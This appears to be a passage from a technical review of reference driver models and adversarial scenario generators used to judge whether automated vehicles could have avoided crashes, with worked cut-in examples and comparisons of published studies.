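The other is the Fuzzy Safety Model, whose software the European Commission's research centre publishes. The model first predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet, by comparing how long the other car needs to close the sideways gap with how long the tested system needs to pass that car completely. If the other car would arrive in time for a collision, the model calculates two measures of risk, each between 0 and 1.

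The *proactive* measure (PFS) assumes that the other car might brake at 7 m/s². It is 0 if the tested system could then stop in time with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and 1 if even its hardest braking, 6 m/s², would not be enough. The *critical* measure (CFS) is about the more immediate danger that the cars will collide even if the other car keeps its speed. The braking rule is

- PFS × 4 m/s² if CFS is 0
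- 4 + CFS × 2 m/s² if CFS is above 0

The braking starts after 0.75 seconds and builds up at the same rate as in the Japanese model. "Fuzzy" refers to the gradual scale between safe and unsafe.

Suppose the tested system is travelling at 30 m/s and a car moving at 22 m/s starts to cut in. At a gap of 84 metres, PFS is about 0.5 and CFS is 0, so the model brakes gently at about 2 m/s². CFS stays at 0 until the gap shrinks to 14 metres. At 12 metres, CFS is 0.75 and the model brakes at 5.5 m/s².

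Little evidence from emergencies supports either model. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) points out that the regulation gives no source or reasons for the Japanese model's values, although the manufacturers have published some background. The Fuzzy Safety Model's developers tested both models on drone recordings of everyday highway traffic.

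### One cut-in under four standards

If the challenger enters 12 metres ahead at the same speeds, the closing speed is 8 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

With full braking at 7.6 m/s² and no delay, the tested system needs 8² / (2 × 7.6), or 4.2 metres. The regulation's formula gives 8²/12 + 0.35 × 8, or 8.1 metres. In the Japanese model, the gap shrinks by 9.2 metres during the 1.15-second delay and by 4.3 metres while the braking builds up. Braking from the remaining closing speed of 5.7 m/s takes another 2.2 metres, for a total of 15.7. The RSS safe distance for these speeds, with the parameters from the earlier worked example, is 109 metres.

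| Standard | Gap needed | When the gap counts | Verdict on a 12-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant full braking | 4.2 m | When braking starts | The tested system could have avoided the crash |
| Cut-in formula in Regulation 157 | 8.1 m | When the challenger's tyre is 0.3 m past the marking | The tested system had to avoid the crash |
| Japanese model | 15.7 m | When the challenger's centre is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | A competent human would have crashed too |
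| RSS | 109 m | When the sideways distance becomes unsafe | The challenger cut in too close and is responsible |

A tester who applied each standard to "a cut-in at 12 metres" would therefore blame the tested system under one part of the regulation and excuse it under another. Much of that conflict arises because the Japanese model starts timing the cut-in earlier than the formula does. Suppose the challenger is 1.8 metres wide, its lane is 3.5 metres wide and it moves sideways at 1 m/s. It takes about 0.78 seconds to get from the model's starting point to the formula's, and the gap shrinks by 6.2 metres in that time. The model's 15.7 metres then corresponds to 9.5 metres at the formula's starting point.

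If the challenger is 12 metres ahead when its tyre is past the marking, it was 18.2 metres ahead when the model's clock started. The model driver avoids the crash, and the formula requires the system to avoid it too. If the challenger was instead 12 metres ahead when the clock started, the gap is only 5.8 metres at the marking. The model driver then crashes, and the formula does not require the system to avoid the collision. The model and the formula conflict only when the gap at the marking is between 8.1 and 9.5 metres. In that range, the formula requires the system to avoid a crash that the model driver would have had. If the challenger moved sideways at 0.7 m/s, the model driver would need only 6.8 metres at the marking, and the model would be stricter than the formula.

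The Fuzzy Safety Model starts even earlier, as soon as it predicts that the paths will meet. From that moment it needs at least 13.2 metres, and more if it does not brake fully from the start. It would detect a challenger moving sideways at 1 m/s as soon as the challenger left the centre of its lane, so it would easily avoid a crash if the challenger was 12 metres ahead when it reached the lane marking.

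Adjusting the clocks cannot make RSS agree with the other standards, because its 109 metres is the gap the challenger should have left. Under RSS, a shorter gap makes the challenger's fault clearer, whereas under the other standards it gives the tested system a better excuse. RSS can still require the tested system to brake if that would safely prevent the crash. The challenger can therefore be at fault for a crash at 12 metres that the tested system was also required to avoid.

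### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both model drivers on 38 near-crashes in which a slower car had cut in. The recordings came from SHRP2, a study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The researchers removed the human driver's braking and kept the car at a steady speed until the model began to brake. The other car always followed its recorded path. Without braking, 24 of the 38 encounters ended in a crash.

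The Japanese model braked in 34 of the encounters, later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds. It crashed three times, although no human driver had. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model takes 1.15 seconds to react however sudden the cut-in is, while people tend to react faster when the situation is more urgent. The other car was still entirely in its own lane when 63% of the human drivers began braking, compared with 35% of the model's responses.

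The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 encounters, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five it braked more than two seconds earlier. In one, it braked for a car two lanes away. The way the model predicts whether paths will meet helps to explain the early braking. With the same lanes as before and cars 4.5 metres long, a car 84 metres ahead triggers the model if it drifts sideways at just 0.15 m/s, which drivers often do without changing lanes. Such a slow drift is enough because, at a closing speed of 8 m/s, the tested system needs almost 12 seconds to pass the car.

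Three crashes in a sample of 38 are not many, and using near-crashes favours the human drivers, since these are by definition encounters that ended without a crash. This bias is probably small, because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful and competent ones, although it excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event. A model of a competent driver should still be able to avoid the crashes that these volunteers avoided.

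With the Japanese model as the reference, the tested system can be excused for a crash that an ordinary attentive driver would have avoided, while with the Fuzzy Safety Model it can be blamed for one that no human would have avoided. For example, a car might drift slightly, continue in its lane for a second or two and then dart across. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have slowed at the first drift, which a person would reasonably have ignored.

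*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, distinguishes being careful, which means noticing risk in good time, from being competent, which means handling critical situations well. On this account, the Japanese model brakes competently but is not careful enough, while the Fuzzy Safety Model is probably too careful. According to the survey, an overly careful reference driver would make automated vehicles too conservative to be useful. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as how soon the other car will close the sideways gap.

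### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, uses a reference driver that responds to urgency. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger as it develops.

It is often unclear when to start timing a driver's reaction in real traffic. In a laboratory, timing can start when a red lamp lights up, but a car edging out of a side road gives no such obvious signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes Engström and colleagues' proposal to start timing at the first surprising evidence of a conflict. The driver then gathers evidence until it is clear that a response is needed.

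Waymo's model simplifies this to a straight line fitted to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until it is fully apparent. With invented values of 0.6 seconds for the intercept and 0.5 for the slope, the driver would respond after 0.8 seconds to a car that swerved across in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.6 seconds to one that took two seconds to drift over. The Japanese model uses the same delay in both cases.

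The reference driver can brake, swerve left or swerve right. Waymo simulates all three and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing the result. The reference driver is also always attentive, which no real driver is. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the current driving population performs at this level.

Evidence for the benchmark comes from an earlier Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes. When the model replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. This result shows that the model is capable, but it probably exaggerates the model's advantage over ordinary drivers, because the sample contains only encounters that ended in a death.

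The test consists only of conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Engineers take these from human crash records, recordings of ordinary driving, Waymo's own road tests and expert knowledge of the area. They usually stage the encounter on a test track, record what the sensors detect and run new software on the recording. They can change the other road users' speeds and positions to make the encounter more dangerous. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it found eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in the suburbs. It added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

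Engineers sort the scenarios into groups by the type of conflict and the type of other road user. In each group, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious crashes than the reference driver. The same limits apply to all vehicle scenarios combined and to all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. A crash between vehicles counts as serious if someone has at least a 5% chance of a serious injury. For a child on foot, the threshold is 1.5%.

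A group of scenarios is useful only if it can separate good drivers from bad ones. Waymo therefore varies the reference driver's response time and checks whether the number of failures changes significantly. If drivers who respond more slowly do just as well, the engineers add more scenarios. This is a sensible way to avoid filling a test with crashes that are trivial or impossible to avoid.

The simulations also gave stable results. When Waymo tested the same software about ten times, a group's score almost always changed by less than 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. For each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies, and the simulator has to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track.

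Two gaps in the test matter for fault. The collision count leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits only the back of Waymo's car, or hits the car while it is stationary. This removes the crash at the red light, but it could also remove one that the car caused by stopping abruptly. Kusano and colleagues argue that the software and the reference driver would have the same outcome in such cases, but the outcomes may differ if one brakes harder than the other. The test also does not estimate the risk that an evasive manoeuvre will cause a crash with someone outside the original conflict. A car could therefore score well by stopping abruptly in fast traffic, though one of Waymo's other tests might catch the problem.

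The company also sets the standard for its own product by choosing the intercept, which determines how quickly the reference driver reacts. Because pedestrians and cyclists are more easily hurt, it currently uses a faster-reacting driver for conflicts with them than for conflicts with vehicles. It intends to make both standards stricter over time. These choices are reasonable, but an outside authority would need to know the intercept values to judge how demanding the test is.

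### What counts as foreseeable

The UN regulation covers only collisions that are foreseeable as well as preventable, and it has no number for "foreseeable". de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose one based on how often drivers meet a situation. They look for a range of gaps and speeds such that

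encounters per hour × chance that an encounter is outside the range = ε

where ε is a limit that somebody has to choose. Anything inside the range is reasonably foreseeable.

The data cover 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a fixed Dutch route and include 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. If ε is one encounter in ten hours, about 2% of cut-ins can be outside the foreseeable range. One range that fits covers gaps of at least 3.1 metres and cars cutting in at 70% or more of the driver's speed. The cut-in from the worked example has a gap of 12 metres and a speed ratio of 73%, so it is foreseeable.

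De Gelder and Op den Camp also applied a statistical method designed for extreme values to the speed ratio alone. With the same ε, this method gives a limit of 81%, so the same cut-in is not foreseeable. If ε is one encounter in a hundred hours, the cut-in is foreseeable under both methods.

A limit of one encounter in ten hours is far too lax for a large fleet. A thousand cars that each drove ten hours a day would meet about a thousand "unforeseeable" cut-ins every day. De Gelder and Op den Camp recognise that large deployments may need a much smaller ε, but 63 hours of data are too few to support one. Their rule of thumb is that even a limit of one encounter in a hundred hours requires about a hundred hours of driving.

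They treat a crash as preventable if a simulated driver crashes in fewer than half of the runs of the same encounter. The driver follows a version of the intelligent driver model, with braking of up to 6 m/s² and a random reaction time that averages 0.92 seconds, so the outcome can differ from run to run.

The verdict on the worked cut-in is close under this rule. If the driver brakes fully after reacting, a crash is avoidable only with a reaction time below 0.83 seconds. About 43% of simulated reactions are that quick, so the driver crashes 57% of the time and the crash counts as not preventable. A gap of 12.4 metres would have reversed the verdict. The required gap also depends on the one-half threshold. It would be 15.6 metres if nine out of ten drivers had to avoid a crash before it counted as preventable, and 10.1 metres if one in ten were enough.

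De Gelder and Op den Camp also estimated how often the simulated driver crashes across all encounters of one kind. It crashed in about 0.2% of cut-ins, 0.08% of encounters in which the car ahead braked and almost none in which it approached a slower vehicle. Multiplying each rate by the number of encounters per hour gives a crash about every 39 hours of driving, far more often than a skilled and attentive person would crash. A standard based on these numbers would be very easy for an autonomous vehicle to meet. The simulated driver cannot steer, and the smoothed data may contain too many extreme encounters, which could explain the high crash rate. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the study as a proof of concept and say that anyone who uses the method for real vehicles must show that the simulation is realistic.

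### Which human, and whether a human is enough

Comparing a fleet with the average driver makes sense for crash rates, since a fleet that crashes less often than average should make the roads safer. The comparison makes much less sense for a single crash, because averaging a driver who brakes after 0.8 seconds with one who is looking at a phone doesn't produce a good standard of driving. The UN regulation's competent and careful driver and Waymo's attentive driver both avoid this problem by removing inattention and keeping human reaction times.

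A tester who uses an attentive human driver as the standard still has to decide how skilled that driver should be. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, grade encounters by difficulty instead of choosing one driver. They measured how hard people braked in 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. A new cut-in is "high-risk" if avoiding a crash requires braking that fewer than 1% of those drivers used, and "infeasible" if it requires harder braking than any of them used. The test leaves out infeasible cases, and the vehicle fails if it crashes in any of the others.

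An advantage of this grading is that it is based on observed behaviour. However, it measures how hard people chose to brake, mostly in cut-ins that required little braking, rather than how hard they could have braked. A frightened but competent driver may therefore be able to handle some of the "infeasible" cases.

There is a good argument for holding a car with no human reaction delay to a higher standard than a human driver. If the car has 12 metres in which to avoid a crash and fails, it is a weak defence that a person would have needed 15.7 metres. Britain's 2024 Act allows a higher standard, since it sets the careful and competent driver only as a minimum.

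The main argument against a higher standard is that it could delay vehicles that would improve safety. De Gelder and Op den Camp observe that it could take a long time to build a vehicle that handles every encounter a skilled driver can, and that a less perfect vehicle might make traffic safer in the meantime. The alternative is to pass a vehicle if it has fewer crashes than the human across all cut-ins, even if it crashes in some where the human would not. They leave open whether the public would accept that. Waymo's groups are a compromise that lets a good result in one cut-in offset a bad one in another, but doesn't let good results with cars offset bad results with cyclists.

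A system's overall record is suitable for deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road, but it cannot determine who was at fault in a single crash. If an attentive human would have avoided the crash, there is a strong case for calling it the tested system's failure, however good that record is. If the human would have crashed too, the tested system may still have had a defect. For example, a planner that took a full second to process a clear sensor reading would need fixing even if it was no slower than a person.

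### Where braking is not enough

The regulation's model drivers come from motorway traffic, where all vehicles travel in the same direction and braking is usually a good response. Even there, braking is not always the best response. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added an evasive lane change to one of the regulation's models and found that the benchmark became more demanding, especially when the speed difference was large.

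Braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it. As a rough example, a car that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² takes about 1.15 seconds to move two metres sideways. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, it needs 9.2 metres to swerve but only 4.2 to brake. At 30 m/s, it needs about 35 metres to swerve and 59 to brake. Swerving becomes the shorter option above about 18 m/s, if the next lane is free.

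At junctions, braking can be the wrong response. Suppose the tested system turns left at 4 m/s across the path of an oncoming car that will arrive in 1.8 seconds. Its front has just entered the oncoming lane, and it must travel eight metres for its rear to clear the lane. A reference driver who takes over at this moment, reacts after 0.75 seconds and accelerates at 2 m/s² clears the lane after 1.75 seconds, just before the oncoming car arrives. A reference driver who brakes like the Japanese model stops across the lane and is hit if the oncoming car does not slow down. A tester with a braking-only model would therefore call the crash unpreventable and excuse the car that failed to yield.

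Adding an accelerator would not fully solve this, because the mistake was starting the turn. As in a two-second replay, a reference driver who takes over only once danger develops cannot undo any bad decision that led to it. To detect the mistake, the tester has to hand over control before the turn, and the reference driver has to be able to judge whether a gap in traffic is long enough, which neither of the regulation's models can do.

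Other parts of these models do not carry over either. The Japanese model starts timing the driver's response when another car strays from the centre of its lane, but a car coming from a side road can be centred in its lane and still be about to cause a crash. On a roundabout, cars approach from the side on curved paths, and a driver often avoids a collision by adjusting both speed and line. When Xiao and colleagues moved their crash generator from city streets to German roundabouts, the share of crashes that the Fuzzy Safety Model could have avoided fell from 88.7% to 57.5%. They link the drop to a driver who can only brake having fewer ways to avoid a crash there.

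## Generating crashes that a competent driver would have avoided

Test designers can also use reference drivers to check what an adversarial generator produces. Xiao and colleagues did this with CARS ("context-aware, responsibility-attributed scenario generation"), a generator they released in May 2026. They report that a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes CARS produced, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other generators.

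### The attribution rule

CARS attributes a crash to the tested system if a reference driver avoids it in a second run where the challenger repeats its path exactly.

The main reference driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model from UN Regulation 157. Xiao and colleagues repeat the check with the regulation's Japanese model and with a driver that brakes as RSS requires. All three follow the tested system's path and can differ from it only by braking. At each moment, the reference driver's speed is the tested system's speed in the first run minus all the speed that the reference driver's braking has removed so far.

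Xiao and colleagues argue that the resulting percentage is a lower bound. A crash was avoidable if a driver who can only brake would have avoided it, and steering might have prevented some of the remaining crashes. An attribution rate of 88.7% would therefore mean that at least 88.7% of the crashes were physically avoidable, given the challenger's path.

This argument works only if a real car could brake as hard as the replayed one, and the subtraction doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the tested system was already braking at 4 m/s² when the Fuzzy Safety Model's output reached its maximum of 6 m/s². The replayed car would slow at 10 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s in 20 metres, although braking at 6 m/s² would take 33 metres. A tested system that brakes too weakly could therefore make the reference driver look better than it is. The error is small if the tested system hardly braked.

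The verdict also depends on how long the second run lasts. A driver who slows slightly will not reach the collision point by the original moment of impact, but could still hit the challenger a second later.

### How CARS produces a crash

CARS chooses the challenger as the scenario runs. At every step, it describes each nearby vehicle with 13 numbers, including its distance, relative speed, sideways offset and time to collision. A classifier turns these into a probability that the vehicle is the main threat. A vehicle becomes the challenger once it has had the highest probability for five steps in a row, which stops the role from switching rapidly back and forth between two cars. In a check on 62 scenes, the classifier's first choice matched the labelled challenger 83.0% of the time.

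A diffusion model then plans how the challenger moves. It is trained to remove random noise added to recorded driving, which lets it turn pure noise into a new, plausible sequence of accelerations and turning rates. CARS plans two seconds at a time, using the map and the recent movements of the tested system and its neighbours.

An ordinary diffusion model predicts a single bell curve around its best guess at each stage of removing noise. That can be a poor description of a driver who might either pull in ahead or drop back, because the average of the two is neither. CARS instead predicts a weighted mixture of eight bell curves for each moment of the plan:

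p(action) = π₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π₈N(μ₈, Σ₈)

Each curve has a weight π, a centre μ and a spread described by Σ. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage the model to use all eight curves and to keep their centres apart.

At this stage the model only imitates traffic. Xiao and colleagues then train it further by reinforcement learning, with the tested system's policy held fixed. The challenger's reward has five parts:

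- a reward for closing the lengthwise gap (closing it from 20 metres to 15 earns 0.25 before weighting)
- a reward for being close sideways, which becomes a penalty if the sideways gap is not shrinking
- a reward for closing the sideways gap quickly
- a bonus for a collision
- a small penalty for the time taken

### Attribution labels the crashes but does not train the challenger

Xiao and colleagues describe the challenger's reward as shaped against a careful and competent driver, but neither the printed formula nor the definitions in the supplement include a term for one. Under these definitions, the challenger earns the collision bonus even if no one could have avoided the crash.

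The reference driver therefore only sorts the crashes afterwards. CARS produced 408 on nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, and the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 362 of them. A tester would keep those 362 and discard the other 46. (One sentence on the project page has this backwards, and would keep only the crashes that the reference driver failed to avoid.)

This makes the result less circular than that of Corso and colleagues, who used the same rule to reward the challenger and to measure success. But it also means something else produced the high attribution rate.

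The most likely explanation is that CARS's challengers drive gently. Their peak acceleration or braking averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with more than 6 m/s² for each of the other generators. The diffusion model learned from ordinary driving, and most of the reward is for a steady approach, so danger tends to build slowly enough for an attentive driver to brake. Xiao and colleagues class 35.6% of the 362 attributable crashes as easy, which usually means the Fuzzy Safety Model needed to brake at no more than 3.4 m/s². They class only 7.2% as hard.

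### Were the other generators built for this test?

The crash totals in the table, except those in the last row, are calculated from the published percentages. "Infeasible motion" is the average share of time steps in which the challenger exceeded a limit on acceleration (7 m/s²), sideways acceleration (3 m/s²) or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (12.65 m/s³). The last column counts attributable crashes in which the challenger stayed within all three limits throughout.

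| Generator | Crashes | Attributable under the Fuzzy Safety Model | Infeasible motion | Attributable and fully feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 411 | 30 (7.3%) | 36.39% | 3 |
| SafeSim | about 29 | 13 (44.8%) | 12.94% | 0 |
| Bezier-CAT | about 573 | 121 (21.1%) | 73.08% | 0 |
| CARS with one bell curve | about 62 | 28 (45.2%) | 27.40% | 7 |
| CARS | 408 | 362 (88.7%) | 0.04% | 352 |

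CARS is clearly the most productive of these generators for a tester who wants crashes that a braking driver could have avoided, but the other three were not designed to produce such crashes.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE. It adjusts all the traffic in a recorded scene until one car collides with the tested system, then searches for a path that would have avoided the collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. The search found such a path for 82.4% of crashes when the tested car repeated its recorded path, and for 86.8% when a rule-based planner drove it. But the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes.

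The crashes and planners may differ, and the standards differ greatly. STRIVE's search can steer and has the challenger's whole path in advance. STRIVE's most common type of crash was head-on, and a driver who can only brake cannot escape an oncoming car that keeps coming. The 7.3% is therefore too low an estimate of the share of STRIVE crashes that a competent person could have avoided, and a figure above 80% is probably too high.

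In *Safe-Sim*, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues gave their generator an adjustable term that favours high relative speeds and collision angles that are hard to avoid, which directly tends to lower the attribution rate. They acknowledge that the planner is not at fault in some of their crashes, and would like to generate more crashes in which it is. The comparison also uses only about 29 Safe-Sim crashes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 62%.

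Bezier-CAT is a rule-based variant of *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). *CAT* picks the challenger's path from candidates proposed by a model of recorded traffic, and takes into account how likely a driver would be to choose each one. In Bezier-CAT, the challenger's peak acceleration averaged 28.9 m/s², almost three times the acceleration of gravity, and its peak turning rate averaged more than one and a half full turns a second. No car can accelerate or turn this fast, so the Bezier-CAT result doesn't show how *CAT* itself would perform.

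The infeasibility figures may also be too high for STRIVE. Its peak acceleration averaged 6.1 m/s², within the limit, so many of its violations probably involve jerk or sideways acceleration. STRIVE plans in half-second steps, and an abrupt change between steps can look like very high jerk when a program resamples the path at ten steps a second. Xiao and colleagues smoothed every path before measuring it, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

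The version of CARS with one bell curve had almost the same attribution rate as SafeSim and far fewer crashes than the full version. The mixture of eight curves therefore seems to account for much of CARS's advantage. But Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the training, so an unlucky training run could explain part of the gap. They tested the full version with seven random seeds, using the same trained challenger each time.

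### Other planners and other roads

Xiao and colleagues then kept the trained challenger and changed either the tested system or the road. The crash totals for the two other planners are again calculated from percentages.

| Test | Crashes | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test on city streets | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Diffusion planner with one bell curve | about 180 | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
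| CTG planner | about 315 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| Chinese highways | 470 | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabout | 927 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

The CARS paper concludes from the planner tests that its method does not depend on the architecture of the tested system. This conclusion is too strong because both of the other planners are diffusion models. CTG also comes from traffic simulation research, not from a company's driving software.

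An attribution rate also depends heavily on how well the tested system drives. If the system braked exactly like the Fuzzy Safety Model, a replay that replaced its braking with the model's, instead of adding the model's braking to it, would attribute none of the crashes to the system, however good the generator was. A planner that rarely brakes for danger will have a high rate against almost any challenger that gives it time to brake.

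Many learned planners do seem to have this weakness. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car directly in the vehicle's path in real camera footage, and compared the plans of six driving models with and without the obstacle. Four of the six barely reacted. Where they still hit the obstacle, they reduced their speed at contact by less than 2 km/h. Even in the best result for any model, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of plans were unsafe. Excluding cases where even braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented a collision hardly changed the results.

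These models work from camera images, unlike the planners in the CARS tests, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests a useful further test. Theodoridis and colleagues used a short round of extra training to teach one of their models to brake hard. Doing the same for a planner tested with CARS, then retesting it, would show whether the challenger can find more than a general failure to brake.

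The highway result gives more reason to suspect the planner. The challenger hardly steered there, and its peak acceleration or braking averaged only 0.45 m/s², about as much as a car slows when its driver eases off the accelerator. Yet the tested system crashed 470 times. Xiao and colleagues had moved both the challenger and the tested system from city streets to highways without retraining either, so the tested system may have been unable to drive there. The main comparison includes no run without a challenger, so it doesn't show how often the tested system would crash in the same traffic anyway.

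"Without retraining" also needs a qualification, because for each new dataset Xiao and colleagues used labelled examples from that dataset to refit the classifier that picks the challenger. Someone testing on a new kind of road would need such labels before using CARS this way.

### A challenger that cannot respond

In the first run, the challenger replans as the tested system moves, and another car can take over the attack. In the second run, the challenger repeats the same path whatever the reference driver does. The replay therefore shows only that the reference driver could have avoided that path. If the reference driver had been in the first run, the challenger might have responded to its early braking by slowing down too and attacking again.

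An ordinary driver would also respond, usually by trying to prevent the crash. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* emphasises that a model can produce a human-like path without accounting for interaction with other road users. The diffusion model's smooth paths are therefore not enough to make the replay realistic. Testers could rerun it with a challenger that yields when it can, and again with one that keeps attacking. A crash that the reference driver avoids in both runs would be much stronger evidence against the tested system.

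### Attributable is not the same as at fault

CARS never checks whether the challenger obeyed traffic law. Suppose a challenger crosses a solid line without signalling and enters 20 metres ahead of the tested system, travelling 8 m/s slower. The Fuzzy Safety Model can avoid a crash from that distance, so under CARS the crash is attributable to the tested system if that system fails to brake. Under the rules in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study of socially acceptable perturbations, the challenger would be at fault for the same crash and would lose reward if it was still crossing the marking one step before impact.

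The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the tested system changes lanes into a challenger travelling beside it. Under the 2020 rule, the tested system is at fault. In the CARS replay, the reference driver follows the same path into the challenger. The Fuzzy Safety Model, as Xiao and colleagues specify it, brakes only if the challenger is entirely ahead, so the reference driver doesn't brake and has the same crash. CARS therefore doesn't attribute the crash to the tested system, even though that system made an obvious mistake.

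Traffic rules matter little to the method, as the roundabout test shows. Xiao and colleagues describe the same roundabout as controlled by signals in one passage and by yield priority in another. A court would need to know which applies before deciding who should have given way, but the attribution rates would be the same either way.

A tester could add a separate check on the challenger's driving. When Wang and colleagues also required successful attacks to obey their road and signal rules and stay within physical limits, the success rate fell only from 92.60% to 92.40%. So lawful attacks may be easy to find, at least against a car that cannot react, as in that test.

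### When the reference drivers disagree

All three reference drivers avoided 301 of the 408 city crashes (73.8%), and all three crashed in nine (2.2%). In the remaining 98, the verdict depends on which reference driver is used.

The published percentages imply that exactly one reference driver crashed in about 82 of those 98. The Japanese model was the one that crashed in roughly 60 of these, and the Fuzzy Safety Model in just over 20. In about 15 others, only RSS avoided the crash.

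The Japanese model brakes late and hard. Its closest approach to the challenger averaged 0.83 metres across the replays, compared with 3.32 metres for the Fuzzy Safety Model and 4.41 for RSS. If only the Japanese model crashes, a tester should therefore check whether the danger was visible early enough for a careful person to slow down. Such a crash is a poor excuse for the tested system, since ordinary drivers have avoided cut-ins that this model failed to avoid. If only RSS avoids the crash, the tested system probably failed to keep a distance that most people don't keep either.

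The RSS column shows how often a car that braked as RSS requires would have avoided the crash. Under RSS, the challenger can still be responsible for a crash that this braking would have avoided, so the column doesn't measure how often the tested system was responsible.

A result is more informative when all three reference drivers avoid the crash than when all three fail to. None of the 301 crashes that all three avoided required unusually early caution, because even the Japanese model, which brakes late, avoided them. Swerving might still have prevented the nine crashes that none of the three avoided, since the reference drivers cannot steer.

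Another reason for caution is that CARS's main results come from urban traffic, while *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* presents the regulation's models for three types of event in motorway driving. Olleja and colleagues argue that such models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them, and that researchers should validate them in every type of scenario they are meant to cover.

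A tester who has to report one figure for the city test could reasonably use 73.8%, the share of crashes that all three reference drivers avoided. With a single reference driver, the figure for the same crashes would range from 79.7% (the Japanese model) to 97.1% (RSS). On the roundabout, the share that all three avoided cannot be above 52.0%, because the Japanese model avoided only that share.

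## Evidence from real driving, real crashes and human judgement

An attribution rate such as 73.8% describes the crashes in one test. It does not measure how often the tested system would have such a crash on a real road, because that also depends on how often real drivers behave as the challenger did.

### Giving each manoeuvre a probability

Naturalistic driving records come from ordinary people driving cars fitted with sensors. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used such records from two University of Michigan projects. They kept only daytime highway driving on dry roads at 20 to 40 m/s, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

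The researchers sorted recordings of real driving into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes with one car nearby. A simulated driver has 33 options: move left, move right, or choose one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². The probability of each option is the share of recorded drivers in the same state who took it. When every simulated car picks an option once a second with these probabilities, the simulation produces ordinary traffic. Over about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the cars' speeds and the gaps between them closely matched the recordings.

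Crashes in this traffic are very rare, so Feng and colleagues add a few hostile moves. They score each move that a nearby car could make:

criticality = probability that a driver makes the move × probability that it then leads to a crash with the tested system

They estimate the crash probability with standard driver models standing in for the tested system. The car with the highest total score becomes the challenger for that second, and its move comes from the distribution

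q = ε × natural probability + (1 − ε) × criticality, scaled to add up to 1

All other cars keep driving naturally. Each run gets a weight to undo the exaggeration. For each second with a challenger, the natural probability of the challenger's move is divided by q, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios.

Suppose a driver in some position would cut in once in 10,000 times, this is the only dangerous option, and ε is 0.5. The challenger then cuts in about half the time. A run with the cut-in gets a weight of about 1/5,000, and a run without it gets 2. The average weight is still 1, and a crash after the cut-in adds only 1/5,000 of a crash to the total. The estimated crash rate is unbiased as long as every move that could lead to a crash keeps some chance of happening, which any ε above zero guarantees.

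Feng and colleagues tested a rule-based driving system and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each run covered 400 metres, and they counted how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| | Rule-based system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Runs needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed with hostile moves added | 87,400 | 23,200 |
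| Reduction | about 500-fold | about 6,000-fold |

(American drivers average 479,000 miles between highway crashes.) The size of the reduction is uncertain. When the team repeated the tests ten times with each of three values of ε, the average reduction ranged from about 240-fold to 390-fold for the rule-based system, and from 15,000-fold to 62,000-fold for the learned one.

Changing fewer than 2% of the moves by nearby cars made the learned system crash in 4.6% of runs. In natural traffic, it would crash in about one run in 6.2 million. Counting the crashes without weighting them would therefore overestimate that rate by a factor of about 285,000.

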